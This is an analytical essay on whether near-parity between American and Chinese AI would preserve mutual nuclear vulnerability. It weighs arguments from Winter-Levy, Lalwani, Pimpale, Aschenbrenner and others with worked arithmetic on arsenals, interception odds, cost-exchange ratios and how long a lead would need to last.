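# Near-equal AI between nuclear rivals and the survival of mutual vulnerability

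## The argument that near-equal AI keeps nuclear rivals vulnerable to each other

The United States and China both hold nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and strike back, so each has a strong reason never to attack the other. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think this could change if one country's AI far outclassed its rival's, because that country might be able to locate and destroy the rival's weapons or shoot down any launched in return. Other writers reply that American and Chinese AI will stay close in ability, and that a rival close behind can repair its defences before the leader has built anything able to disarm it. Both countries would then remain open to nuclear retaliation, as they are now.

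### Second strikes and disarming strikes

Nuclear strategists base deterrence on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Two states that both have this capability are mutually vulnerable, because each can devastate the other even after being struck first. Mutual vulnerability also limits what a stronger state can demand of a weaker one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the example of Russia in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters for which Russia would risk nuclear war.

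States protect their second strike by spreading weapons over platforms that are hard to destroy for different reasons. The American triad consists of ballistic missiles in hardened silos, missiles on nuclear-powered submarines, and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which Winter-Levy thinks American voters would never have accepted. An attacker has to defeat every type of platform at once, and a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

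A disarming strike is a first strike that, combined with any missile defence the attacker has, leaves the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in return. Damage limitation means destroying or intercepting enough enemy weapons to reduce the harm of retaliation without removing it. Winter-Levy reports that most academic theorists would call the ability to destroy 90 per cent of a rival's arsenal close to useless, since the remaining tenth would still ruin the attacker. American policy has long taken the opposite view. Its supporters see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and they think a state that can limit its losses can make more credible threats. What counts as "unacceptable" depends on the stakes and on the leaders who must decide, so no technical measure can settle it. Even a sound argument that near-equal AI rules out a disarming strike would therefore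 leave room for damage limitation.

Writers on AI tend to use a wider term, decisive strategic advantage, which means a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all its rivals. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the dominant state can secure the outcomes it prefers and keep that position indefinitely. A disarming capability is one route to such dominance, and some authors come close to equating the two. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale writes that a state has a decisive strategic advantage once it can knock out every other state's nuclear arsenal simultaneously without suffering unacceptable damage.

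### Two ways to measure a lead in AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Its weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, so the weights are worth stealing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a RAND research brief warning that thieves could "exploit the model for their own use". Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI. American companies, working with partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, produce most of the advanced chips that provide compute, according to policy researcher Miles Brundage's chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A fast follower is a developer that reproduces the leader's results soon afterwards, for example through distillation, which means training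 a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

How far a follower trails depends on whether the gap is measured in time or in capability. The calendar lead is the time between the leader reaching a level of AI capability and the follower reaching it. The capability lead is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's on the same day.

A lead measured in months can stay the same while the gap in capability grows. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. On that scheme, if the leader gains one level a month and the follower trails by six months, the follower is six levels behind. If both gain five levels a month and the delay stays at six months, the follower is thirty levels behind and faces a far stronger opponent. How reassuring it is that "the gap is only months" therefore depends on how fast AI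 is improving.

### The premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. A state can turn an AI lead into a disarming capability only if the lead is at least a certain size.
2. The gap between the United States and China is smaller than that, and it will stay smaller.
3. A rival that close behind can restore the survivability of its forces in time.
4. So neither state can disarm the other, and both remain vulnerable.

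The first two premises already imply the conclusion. If disarming a rival takes a lead of some minimum size, and no country's lead reaches that size, no country is disarmed. The claim about restoring forces in time explains why there should be a minimum at all. The leader must first turn better AI into sensors, interceptors and weapons, and the other side can act during that time.

The lead a state needs before it could disarm its rival depends on two durations. Build-out time (B) is the time from having the necessary AI to having fielded weapons and sensors that could disarm the rival. Countermeasure time (C) is the time the rival needs to restore the survivability of its forces. Suppose the leader gets the necessary AI at month 0, and the follower, L months behind, starts on countermeasures only once it has equally good AI. The leader completes its build-out at month B, and the follower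 completes its countermeasures at month L + C. The leader has a period in which it could strike only if L + C is greater than B, so its lead must exceed B − C. If build-out takes 36 months and countermeasures take 24 (both figures invented for illustration), the leader needs a lead of more than 12 months.

The argument can fail if countermeasures take longer than the build-out. B − C is then negative, and two states with equally good AI could both be exposed for a while. The argument therefore requires both a small gap in AI and that states can protect their nuclear forces faster than rivals can build the means to destroy them.

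A follower can begin protecting its nuclear forces before its AI matches the leader's. In the same interview for 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described countermeasures that require little technology, such as netting over roads, decoy launchers and faster trucks. Starting on these early shortens or removes the leader's opportunity, but the follower has to know that it is in danger. Winter-Levy pointed out that a state might use AI to extract much more from the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and its rival might see no outward sign of the change. New interceptors or large numbers of ocean sensors would be much harder to miss.

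For Winter-Levy, the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states can adapt. The Cold War offers a partial test. From the 1960s to the 1980s the Soviet Union was slow to quiet its submarines, which also had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and the US Navy became fairly good at tracking them. According to the account he cites, the American advantage never came near what a disarming strike would have required. The Soviet Union adapted in time, but so slowly that its force was more exposed than most people realised.

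### Where the argument appears

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes this argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain. The essay examines the idea that great powers will deter one another from reaching superintelligence alone by threatening to sabotage, or even bomb, each other's AI projects. Delaney argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself give the United States supremacy, because "the gap in capabilities is what counts". If China's AI always remained nearly as good, China would be unlikely to lose its place as a great power.

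Delaney returns to this point when he lists reasons why China might not act pre-emptively. Chinese leaders may expect to catch up quickly. If AI progress is fairly slow, or if China can still steal poorly guarded weights late in the process, a large lead may never open, and China would have nothing to pre-empt. But Delaney also notes that China has less compute and might fail to keep up even with the same models as the United States. His essay also makes the opposite case, that a small lead could grow quickly once one side automates AI research, and that the leader could use it to interfere with its rival's AI work as well as to arm itself.

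Delaney says he does not endorse every reason he lists; he gathered the strongest ones from the literature and added some of his own. The essay is good evidence that AI strategists take the near-parity argument seriously, but much weaker evidence that Delaney believes it. He estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone reaches superintelligence.

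Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take a firmer position, arguing against the belief that a country should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. They write that supporters of a race seem to imagine some level N at which AI gives a decisive strategic advantage over anyone with weaker AI, including a rival at level N − 1. They see no good reason to expect such a sharp step. Perhaps a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one just behind it.

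Proponents of this argument consider it an open question whether anyone can open a gap of that size, though they lean towards doubt. Extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, which makes pushing the frontier forward harder than catching up to it. Followers can also train their models on the outputs of the leader's model or, most importantly, steal its weights. On a five-level scale of security, the leading AI companies are at about level two or three, and only level five would stop the best-resourced operations by a hostile state. A rival that can always steal the leader's weights, and has the skill to use them, will not fall far behind.

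This foundation is weaker than it first looks because it depends on bad security, which a government could decide to fix, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a few months would be enough. They also concede that AI systems that keep finding better training algorithms could produce a substantial lead. They use the closeness of rivals to cast doubt on a decisive strategic advantage, but they do not conclude that both sides' second strikes would be secure. In the same paper, they count nuclear instability among the catastrophic risks of AI development, since AI-based intelligence work could reveal where missiles and submarines are.

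An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point makes a similar argument about the long contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them, though it makes no claim about Chinese and American models in particular. It argues that because technology now changes and spreads faster, decisive advantages in lead time may prove "both fleeting and hard to assess in real time". If so, the leading country might briefly hold a decisive advantage without being able to recognise it.

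*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also reports the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived, citing Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and *Against racing to AGI*. Two of its three authors wrote that earlier paper, so the later one adds little independent support. It does warn, however, that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make governments quick to launch in a crisis.

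### The claim it answers

This argument is a reply to the bolder claim that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrents. The best-known statement of that claim is *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of the long essay *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. He writes that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", a line quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) summarise the method he has in mind as using sensors to find the enemy's weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them. Aschenbrenner mainly disputes the idea that the necessary lead is long. He thinks a few months could suffice in a rapid intelligence explosion, where AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

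*Demonstrating Restraint* raises the possibility that a small initial lead in AI could compound into a much larger one, so a small gap today might not stay small. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* disputes the claim that rivals can restore their forces in time. It argues that technical progress has always been slow enough for states to invest in their second strike before a rival could exploit a breakthrough, and that automated military research would end that grace period.

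In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes the same attack through the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel what the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI then cuts the cost of the leader's interceptor to $100,000 while the laggard's missile still costs $1 million, the laggard can no longer restore its security by building more missiles. The example somewhat overstates his case, because it assumes that interceptor costs fall a hundredfold, whereas he forecasts a roughly tenfold fall for military hardware by the mid-2030s. That would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile.

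The mechanism depends on a difference in AI between the two sides. If the follower has equally good AI and its costs fall by the same factor, the ratio returns to ten to one. Pimpale and the near-parity writers could therefore agree that a large lead is dangerous and a small one much less so. They disagree about whether a large lead is coming.

Some sceptics doubt that any lead in AI would be enough to end mutual vulnerability. The academics Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons are old, fairly simple machines without network connections, and that states could harden them further, for instance with systems that launch automatically if the leadership dies. They think it is possible that AGI could disable such arsenals, but "far from obvious". The political scientist James Fearon goes further in his chapter for Perry World House, arguing that mutual vulnerability would survive even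 between a state that has AGI and one that has none, because the weaker state has so many options, including smuggling small nuclear devices into the other's cities. He accepts that AGI might weaken the second-strike ability of current forces, but expects states to restore it through an arms race.

If Fearon is right, the size of the gap between American and Chinese AI hardly matters for deterrence, and the near-parity argument is redundant. The gap matters to people who think a big enough lead could disarm a nuclear power, or who, like Lalwani and Winter-Levy, cannot rule it out. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect second strikes to survive, and think a threatened state can often protect its forces without frontier AI. But they make an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. Lalwani said the calculation about nuclear deterrence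 could really change in that case.

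## What a disarming capability would have to do

A lead in AI threatens mutual vulnerability only if the leader can use it to destroy or stop nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons. How hard that is depends first on the rival's arsenal. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated nuclear arsenals as of January 2026 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

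| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads (military stockpile) | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at operational bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Launchers for intercontinental land-based missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Ballistic-missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Warheads for those submarines | 1,895 | 928 | 72 |

The Chinese launcher total adds up the entries for individual missile types and leaves out the shorter-range DF-26. All these numbers are estimates. The American and Russian ones have become harder to check since February 2026, when New START expired and official declarations ended. For China, Kristensen (2026) counts 601 warheads for operational forces, plus dozens that China has probably made or is making for new launchers. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024 (Breaking Defense, 2025) and expects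 more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. That would still be only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

China keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. If it were attacked by surprise, it could therefore fire far fewer than 620. After weeks of rising tension, with warheads mounted and launchers dispersed, it could fire many more. An attacker's task depends on the victim's state of alert as well as the size of its arsenal.

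### The tasks

Silos do not move, so an attacker knows where they are, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit. Missiles are now accurate enough that destroying silos is the easiest part of the problem. Pimpale cites a secret American study from 1983 that concluded, on generous assumptions, that the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. China has responded to the danger by building more silos. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, it has added about 350 silo launchers to some 140 older silo and road-mobile launchers. Kristensen and Korda estimate only about 150 warheads for 320 of the new silos, but an attacker who cannot tell a loaded silo from an empty one has to destroy all 320.

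Mobile launchers are easy to destroy but hard to find. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani described crews hiding them under bridges and in tunnels, and moving them in short bursts at night or under cloud. The attacker has to locate every launcher, deep inside enemy territory, within minutes or hours. Winter-Levy thinks AI is unusually well suited to this problem, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and better processing could shrink the search area. Pimpale adds that Russia and China keep these launchers in garrison in peacetime, so they become hard to find only after a government has sensed danger and sent them out.

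Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies have to listen for submarines, which are designed to be quieter than the ocean around them. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide. Winter-Levy cites an assessment by the analyst Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will probably remain reliable second-strike forces for at least twenty years. Pimpale is less confident. He thinks a large constellation of radar and laser satellites could occasionally expose submarines, and that underwater drones could then follow them if AI makes the drones autonomous enough.

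If an attacker missed one submarine, the possible retaliation would depend on how many warheads it carried. Winter-Levy's figure, given in section one, is up to 200 on a single boat. The SIPRI estimates imply about 80 to 100 on an American submarine under normal loading and 12 on a Chinese one.

The attacker also has to act before the victim fires. States can protect their silo-based missiles by launching on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China. The Pentagon believes that China's satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes (Erickson 2025). Launching on warning is dangerous because the warning can be false. In 1980 President Carter's national security adviser received a false report that hundreds of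 missiles were on their way, and the correction reached him about a minute before he planned to call the president. Pimpale thinks weakening launch on warning is the part of a disarming strike that depends least on AI, but that it would not be enough, since the attacker would still have to deal with submarines and dispersed launchers.

An attacker could try to cut the links that carry launch orders instead of destroying the weapons. The American command network contains more than 150 systems, and some states have bunkers 700 metres underground, too deep for even a large nuclear weapon to destroy. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker cut these links, but also the hardest to assess. He thinks it might buy time for the rest of an attack. Cutting off the leadership might still fail to prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the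 prime minister, which may order the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, but Pimpale says it only passed launch authority to a bunker crew.

The last task is to shoot down whatever survives and launches. The United States has 44 interceptors for defending its territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If shots fail independently, at least one of three shots at the same warhead will hit about 91 per cent of the time. The 44 interceptors would therefore be enough for about fourteen warheads, if the victim sent no decoys. They could not stop weapons that arrive by other means, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

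### How much would get through

Suppose the victim has 600 warheads, roughly China's present number, and the attacker destroys 95 per cent of them before launch. Thirty survive, and if the attacker's defences stop 90 per cent of those, three get through. This assumes that the victim launches every surviving warhead and that the defences work as well against thirty warheads as against one.

Three is the average number of warheads that would get through, and a government deciding whether to attack would care about the spread around that average. If each interception has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of stopping all thirty warheads is 0.9 to the power of thirty, or about 4 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the defences would need about a 99.6 per cent chance of stopping each one.

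Destroying every weapon on the ground is just as demanding. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and each outcome is independent of the others, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. For the 475 Chinese launchers in the table, it is only about 62 per cent, even at 99.9 per cent each.

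A single cause can save or doom many real targets together, so their chances of survival are not independent. If the victim's early warning works, hundreds of missiles may escape at once. A flaw in the attacker's method for tracking submarines could leave the whole fleet undetected, and a decoy that works against one interceptor will probably work against the next.

Shared causes can make complete success more likely than multiplying the individual probabilities suggests, while making failure much worse. For example, an attack that depends entirely on surprise might have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 100 targets and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none. On average one target survives, as in the independent case, but the chance of complete success is 99 per cent instead of 37. If surprise fails, the attacker faces the entire arsenal. Most of the risk in such an attack lies in whether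 a few assumptions are correct, and the attacker cannot rehearse against the rival's real systems. As Winter-Levy pointed out, testing malware on a rival's actual command network could look like the start of a first strike.

Warheads are also clustered. Thirty Chinese warheads is two and a half submarine loads, so an attacker that destroyed every silo, launcher and bomber could still leave that many if it lost track of three submarines. A strike can therefore destroy 95 per cent of an arsenal and still fail completely at one task.

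### One method or several together

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying the arsenal in a first strike (a "splendid first strike"), disabling command and communications, and building missile defences good enough to remove the threat of retaliation. They doubt that any of these would work, because submarines are very hard to find, command systems have many backups, and the side launching missiles has the advantage over the side trying to intercept them. The threatened state could also respond to each approach.

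Lalwani's broadest doubt is whether a state could be certain it had found every weapon. It would have to be sure it had seen through every deception, and AI can help with deception too. She asked what a president would do if told that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. He might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not stake his country on an operation that nobody had ever tested.

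Assessing each route separately probably makes the attacker's position look worse than it is, because one route can make up for another's failures. In the arithmetic above, a strike that destroys 95 per cent and defences that stop 90 per cent of the rest together stop 99.5 per cent of the original warheads. Without defences, a strike would have to destroy 597 of the 600 to do as well. Winter-Levy partly concedes this when he says a cyberattack might buy time to find submarines and launchers.

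*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a first strike, defences and an attack on command systems could work in combination even though each would fail alone. It considers a first strike unlikely to succeed by itself, even with a large technological lead, partly because camouflage and decoy vehicles are cheap. It also doubts that defences could stop a full retaliation. But defences might only have to stop the weapons that survive a first strike, and an attack on command systems could delay retaliation by minutes or hours, so the attacker would not have to hit everything at once.

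Pimpale goes further and says missile defence is what makes the scheme viable. The satellites, interceptors and guidance systems he has in mind all use known technologies, but states have not fielded enough of them because they cost too much or take too long to build. AI would make them affordable by automating most of the design, integration and management work. He thinks the most feasible version is a surprise attack in peacetime, when the only weapons in unknown locations are on a handful of submarines. He estimates that going from a sufficient AI lead to a working capability would take two to five years.

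These accounts differ less over physics than over whether an attacker can assemble a combination of capabilities without the rival noticing and adapting. Missile defence does the most to compensate for an imperfect strike, but it would be very hard to hide. Pimpale envisages around 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thousands on the ground, and a rival would see a constellation of that size long before it was complete. He suggests that an attacker could disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as a space data centre, but accepts that espionage could expose a covert plan. So the combination weakens Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case in theory, but in practice it gives the threatened state more warning. The question then is whether that state has the resources to respond.

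### The cost-exchange ratio

Since the Cold War, strategists have used the cost-exchange ratio to judge whether a defender can keep up with a rival that builds more missiles. In Pimpale's illustration, described in section one, AI cuts the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it stops still costs $1 million. At the lower price, the retaliating state can no longer win by building more missiles.

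In the illustration, the defence fires one interceptor at each missile. If interceptors hit 55 per cent of the time, the defence needs three shots at each warhead to stop about nine in ten. If each missile carries one warhead and four decoys that cost almost nothing, and the defence cannot tell them apart, it has to fire three shots at each of the five objects, or fifteen in all. The table shows what stopping one $1 million missile would cost under these invented assumptions.

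| Interceptor price | One shot | Three shots | Three shots, four decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $30 million | $150 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $3 million | $15 million |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $1.5 million |

If interceptor prices fall roughly tenfold, as Pimpale forecasts, the defence breaks even only if every shot hits and there are no decoys. Even after a hundredfold fall, cheap and convincing decoys would return the advantage to the retaliating state. AI would therefore have to both make interceptors cheaper for the attacker and learn to tell real warheads from decoys. The second task requires reliable data on the rival's decoys, which Winter-Levy expects rivals to hide or to corrupt by staging misleading missile tests.

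To see how far prices could fall, Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. He thinks AI could do much of this work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent covers welding, assembly, launches, materials and bought-in parts, along with some engineering. If AI made research, development, administration and sales free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold fall would also require cutting the remaining costs by about two-thirds to four-fifths.

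Pimpale replies that parts are expensive largely because the cost of testing and design is spread over few units. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may be worth a few thousand. He also expects larger savings in defence, where companies spend heavily on paperwork and on staff with security clearances. This is plausible for some components, but the evidence for a tenfold fall is extrapolated from two space companies, neither of which makes interceptors. Mass production would also cut unit costs for any state that ordered 100,000 of something, with or without better AI.

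Total cost matters as well as cost ratios. A fleet of 100,000 orbital interceptors would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each. At $1 million each, it would cost $100 billion, which a superpower could afford. SIPRI cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile-defence system. Winter-Levy mentioned a figure of about $3.5 trillion over twenty years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. These estimates cover different designs and periods, so they do not establish how much a system against China would cost.

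The ratio also leaves out speed. A state with the cost advantage can still lose if it cannot build quickly enough. SIPRI's estimate of China's stockpile rose by only about 20 warheads during 2025. Decoys, tunnels and empty silos do not need warheads, so they are the more likely first response to a sudden threat.

### How many surviving warheads deter

Whether three warheads getting through counts as success depends on who is judging. The academic theorists described in section one consider destroying 90 per cent of a rival's arsenal nearly useless, and against China today that would leave 62 warheads. Three warheads would be a much harder case for them, because three could still destroy three cities. Supporters of damage limitation would see a large improvement, though few would call the outcome painless.

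Talmadge (2019) wrote in *China and Nuclear Weapons* that Washington has long resisted acknowledging that the United States and China are mutually vulnerable, and that Chinese efforts to make a small arsenal more survivable therefore cause it anxiety. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who were alarmed that the United States would not answer a simple question: "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?" They consider the decision whether to keep a damage-limiting capability against China central to American nuclear strategy, but found little public debate about it.

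In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang used a simplified model of nuclear exchanges to assess China's ability to retaliate after a hypothetical Soviet strike in 1984 and hypothetical American strikes in 2000 and 2010. In each case, that ability was far from assured. He concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. China relied on what he elsewhere calls first-strike uncertainty, keeping the other side from being confident that a disarming strike would succeed completely.

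If Wu is right, an attacker has to be confident of destroying practically all of China's weapons. That confidence is hard to reach because the chance of missing at least one weapon grows with the number of targets. But the uncertainty has to be large enough to deter an attack. Wu notes in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China in 1969, even though China already had nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only after it deployed the DF-3 missile in the mid-1970s, and China's own leaders were not confident of it until the mid-1980s.

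The United States did not attack China in 2000 or 2010, but it had little reason to, so the peace of those years does not prove that an uncertain threat of retaliation prevented a strike. In a crisis over something both sides valued highly, an attacker might accept more risk. Pimpale thinks that states already at war, and authoritarian governments, may be more willing to absorb losses, and that whether a strike counted as a success would depend largely on the attacker's readiness to lose a city or two. He also argues that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, weakening the moral taboo that has restrained leaders so far.

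The size of the AI lead that would make a disarming strike possible therefore depends on how much loss the attacker would accept. A government prepared to lose three cities might consider the combination of 95 and 90 per cent enough, but one unwilling to lose any would need defences that almost never fail and a lead large enough to build them. Wu (2019) thought China's economic and technical capacity made it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level. He made that judgement before most of the new silos appeared and before anyone had seriously costed an AI-built missile defence. The silos strengthen his judgement, but cheap interceptors would weaken it if the United States could build them before China had time to respond.

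## How long a lead a disarming capability would need

Few writers on AI and nuclear strategy say how far ahead a state would have to be to disarm a nuclear rival. Most say only that the lead would have to be large or AI progress very fast. Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the best-known figures of one to three years, or only months if AI improves explosively. Govind Pimpale doesn't specify a lead but estimates how long the necessary weapons and sensors would take to build. The required lead also depends on how quickly the threatened state could protect its forces, and past arms races offer some evidence on that.

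### Aschenbrenner's one to three years

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He writes that a couple of years would mean complete dominance, including the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. His shorter estimate of months, mentioned in section one, assumes that the leader would soon have substantially superhuman systems while its rival had roughly human-level ones.

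The longer figure depends on how much military progress AI can produce in a year. Aschenbrenner supposes that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years equals twenty or thirty years of military technology, which is how far ahead he puts the coalition in 1991. If superintelligence only tripled the pace, a twenty-year advantage would require a lead of almost seven years. He does not derive the tenfold rate, and he admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction could slow progress.

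The Gulf War shows that a technical lead of two or three decades can decide a conventional battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition could miss many Iraqi tanks and guns and still win, whereas an attacker trying to disarm China could lose several cities by missing one submarine. The coalition also bombed for weeks before sending in ground troops, so it could correct its mistakes as it went, while a disarming strike has to work the first time.

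Aschenbrenner's other example is Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which he says Israel and its allies intercepted 99 per cent of 300 missiles. That leaves about three, the same number that got through in the worked example of section two. This was a successful defence because the warheads were conventional, but three nuclear warheads would be a catastrophe. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that Israel's Iron Dome is also a poor guide, because shielding a small country from small rockets is vastly easier than shielding the continental United States from Russian or Chinese missiles.

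The coalition also went to war with weapons that already existed in large numbers. A state that reaches superintelligence first would begin with better designs but would still have to manufacture the weapons. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to close that gap and thinks economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year. If growth reached 30 per cent, a one-year head start would make the leader's economy 30 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, and a three-year head start would make it about 2.2 times as large. Arms production could grow much faster than the whole economy, so this does not refute him. But it does suggest that a state with a one-year lead would have to win mainly through better weapons, because its advantage in output would not be overwhelming.

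Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months might be enough relies less on factories than his estimate of years does. He suggests that the first superintelligent systems might win before anyone had deployed them widely, by hacking a rival's military to shut it down, by threatening every enemy leader with small swarms of drones, or by creating new biological weapons. Any of these might frighten a government into giving way, but none would obviously stop a submarine captain who already has orders to follow if his government is destroyed. For nuclear forces, his estimate of months has much weaker support than his estimate of years.

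He also doubts that a very short lead would be worth much. With a lead of only two months, he expects both sides to keep inventing weapons that upset deterrence, and he thinks even a narrow American win would probably be pyrrhic. He recommends a two-year lead to allow time for making superintelligence safe, not as an estimate of how long disarming China would take. In a footnote, he predicts that states will be tempted to disable a rival's AI computing clusters before the rival has converted superintelligence into a physical advantage. He thus assumes a build-out period during which the side that is behind can still act.

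*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which questions the whole case for racing to superintelligence, argues that the first developer would gain a decisive military advantage only if its AI could stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening retaliation. A technology that spread gradually through economies, as Industrial Revolution technologies did, would not necessarily give the leading state such an advantage.

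### Pimpale's two to five years

Pimpale says he is not setting a fixed lead. Some of the technologies he discusses would need a very large lead and others might work with a small one, though a smaller lead always makes the task harder. He estimates that building the capability would take two to five years once a state has "a sufficient AI lead", but he never defines "sufficient", so the estimate doesn't show how far ahead the state must be.

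He reaches the range by looking at the main systems separately. In two to four years, a state with enough of an advantage in AI research could build the surveillance needed to find submarines, and the satellites would probably take longest. Missile defences good enough to stop a weakened retaliation would take three to five years. The low end of his overall range is therefore hard to reach, since the defences would need three years even if every project ran in parallel. Two years would be enough only for an attacker prepared to rely on surprise and very little missile defence.

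The scenario behind these figures is set between 2032 and 2038. In it, AI has kept improving at its recent pace and can do almost all routine office work and most programming, but is not necessarily superintelligent. Pimpale's main worry is manufacturing. He expects AI to be good at designing a cheap interceptor, but building hundreds of thousands of them to a consistent standard depends on know-how that nobody has written down. He adds that even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run its experiments.

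Some of the build-out might begin before the AI lead does. Pimpale believes a state could already build satellites that continuously track trucks across an entire country, without any advantage in AI, and the United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a system in 2028. A leader can save time by building the hardware first and adding better software once it exists, just as a follower can start on countermeasures early.

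Aschenbrenner and Pimpale also differ on when the lead time begins. Aschenbrenner counts from superintelligence, while Pimpale counts from a lead in much less powerful AI. Both starting points are uncertain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question what level of AI a decisive strategic advantage would require. A leading state could not be sure when its own build-out had become possible, and its rival would be just as unsure when to worry.

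### When a window opens

Winter-Levy's test, introduced in section one, compares how fast AI progress becomes military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the state adapts more slowly, he expects a window of vulnerability, whether because AI progress is extremely fast or because bureaucracy and politics hold the state back. He thinks such windows are especially dangerous because the balance could shift from one year to the next.

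He puts no numbers on the two speeds, but we can make the same comparison in months using the condition from section one. A window opens only if build-out time is shorter than the calendar lead plus countermeasure time. The figures below are invented to illustrate this condition.

Suppose the leader is 8 months ahead, close to the 7-month lead Pimpale thinks the United States currently has over China. The rival starts making its forces safe again when its AI catches up, and this takes 12 months, so it finishes in month 20. The leader must complete its build-out before then. An 18-month build-out would leave a two-month window, but a 24-month one, Pimpale's shortest estimate, would leave none. Each row of the table changes one assumption, except the last two, where the rival both starts early and works slowly.

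| Assumption | Countermeasures start | Build-out must take less than |
|---|---|---|
| 8-month lead, 12 months of countermeasures | month 8 | 20 months |
| Lead of 2 months | month 2 | 14 months |
| Lead of 24 months | month 24 | 36 months |
| Countermeasures take 3 months | month 8 | 11 months |
| Countermeasures take 36 months | month 8 | 44 months |
| Rival sees construction in month 3 | month 3 | 15 months |
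| Same, but it works at half speed until its AI catches up | month 3 | 17.5 months |
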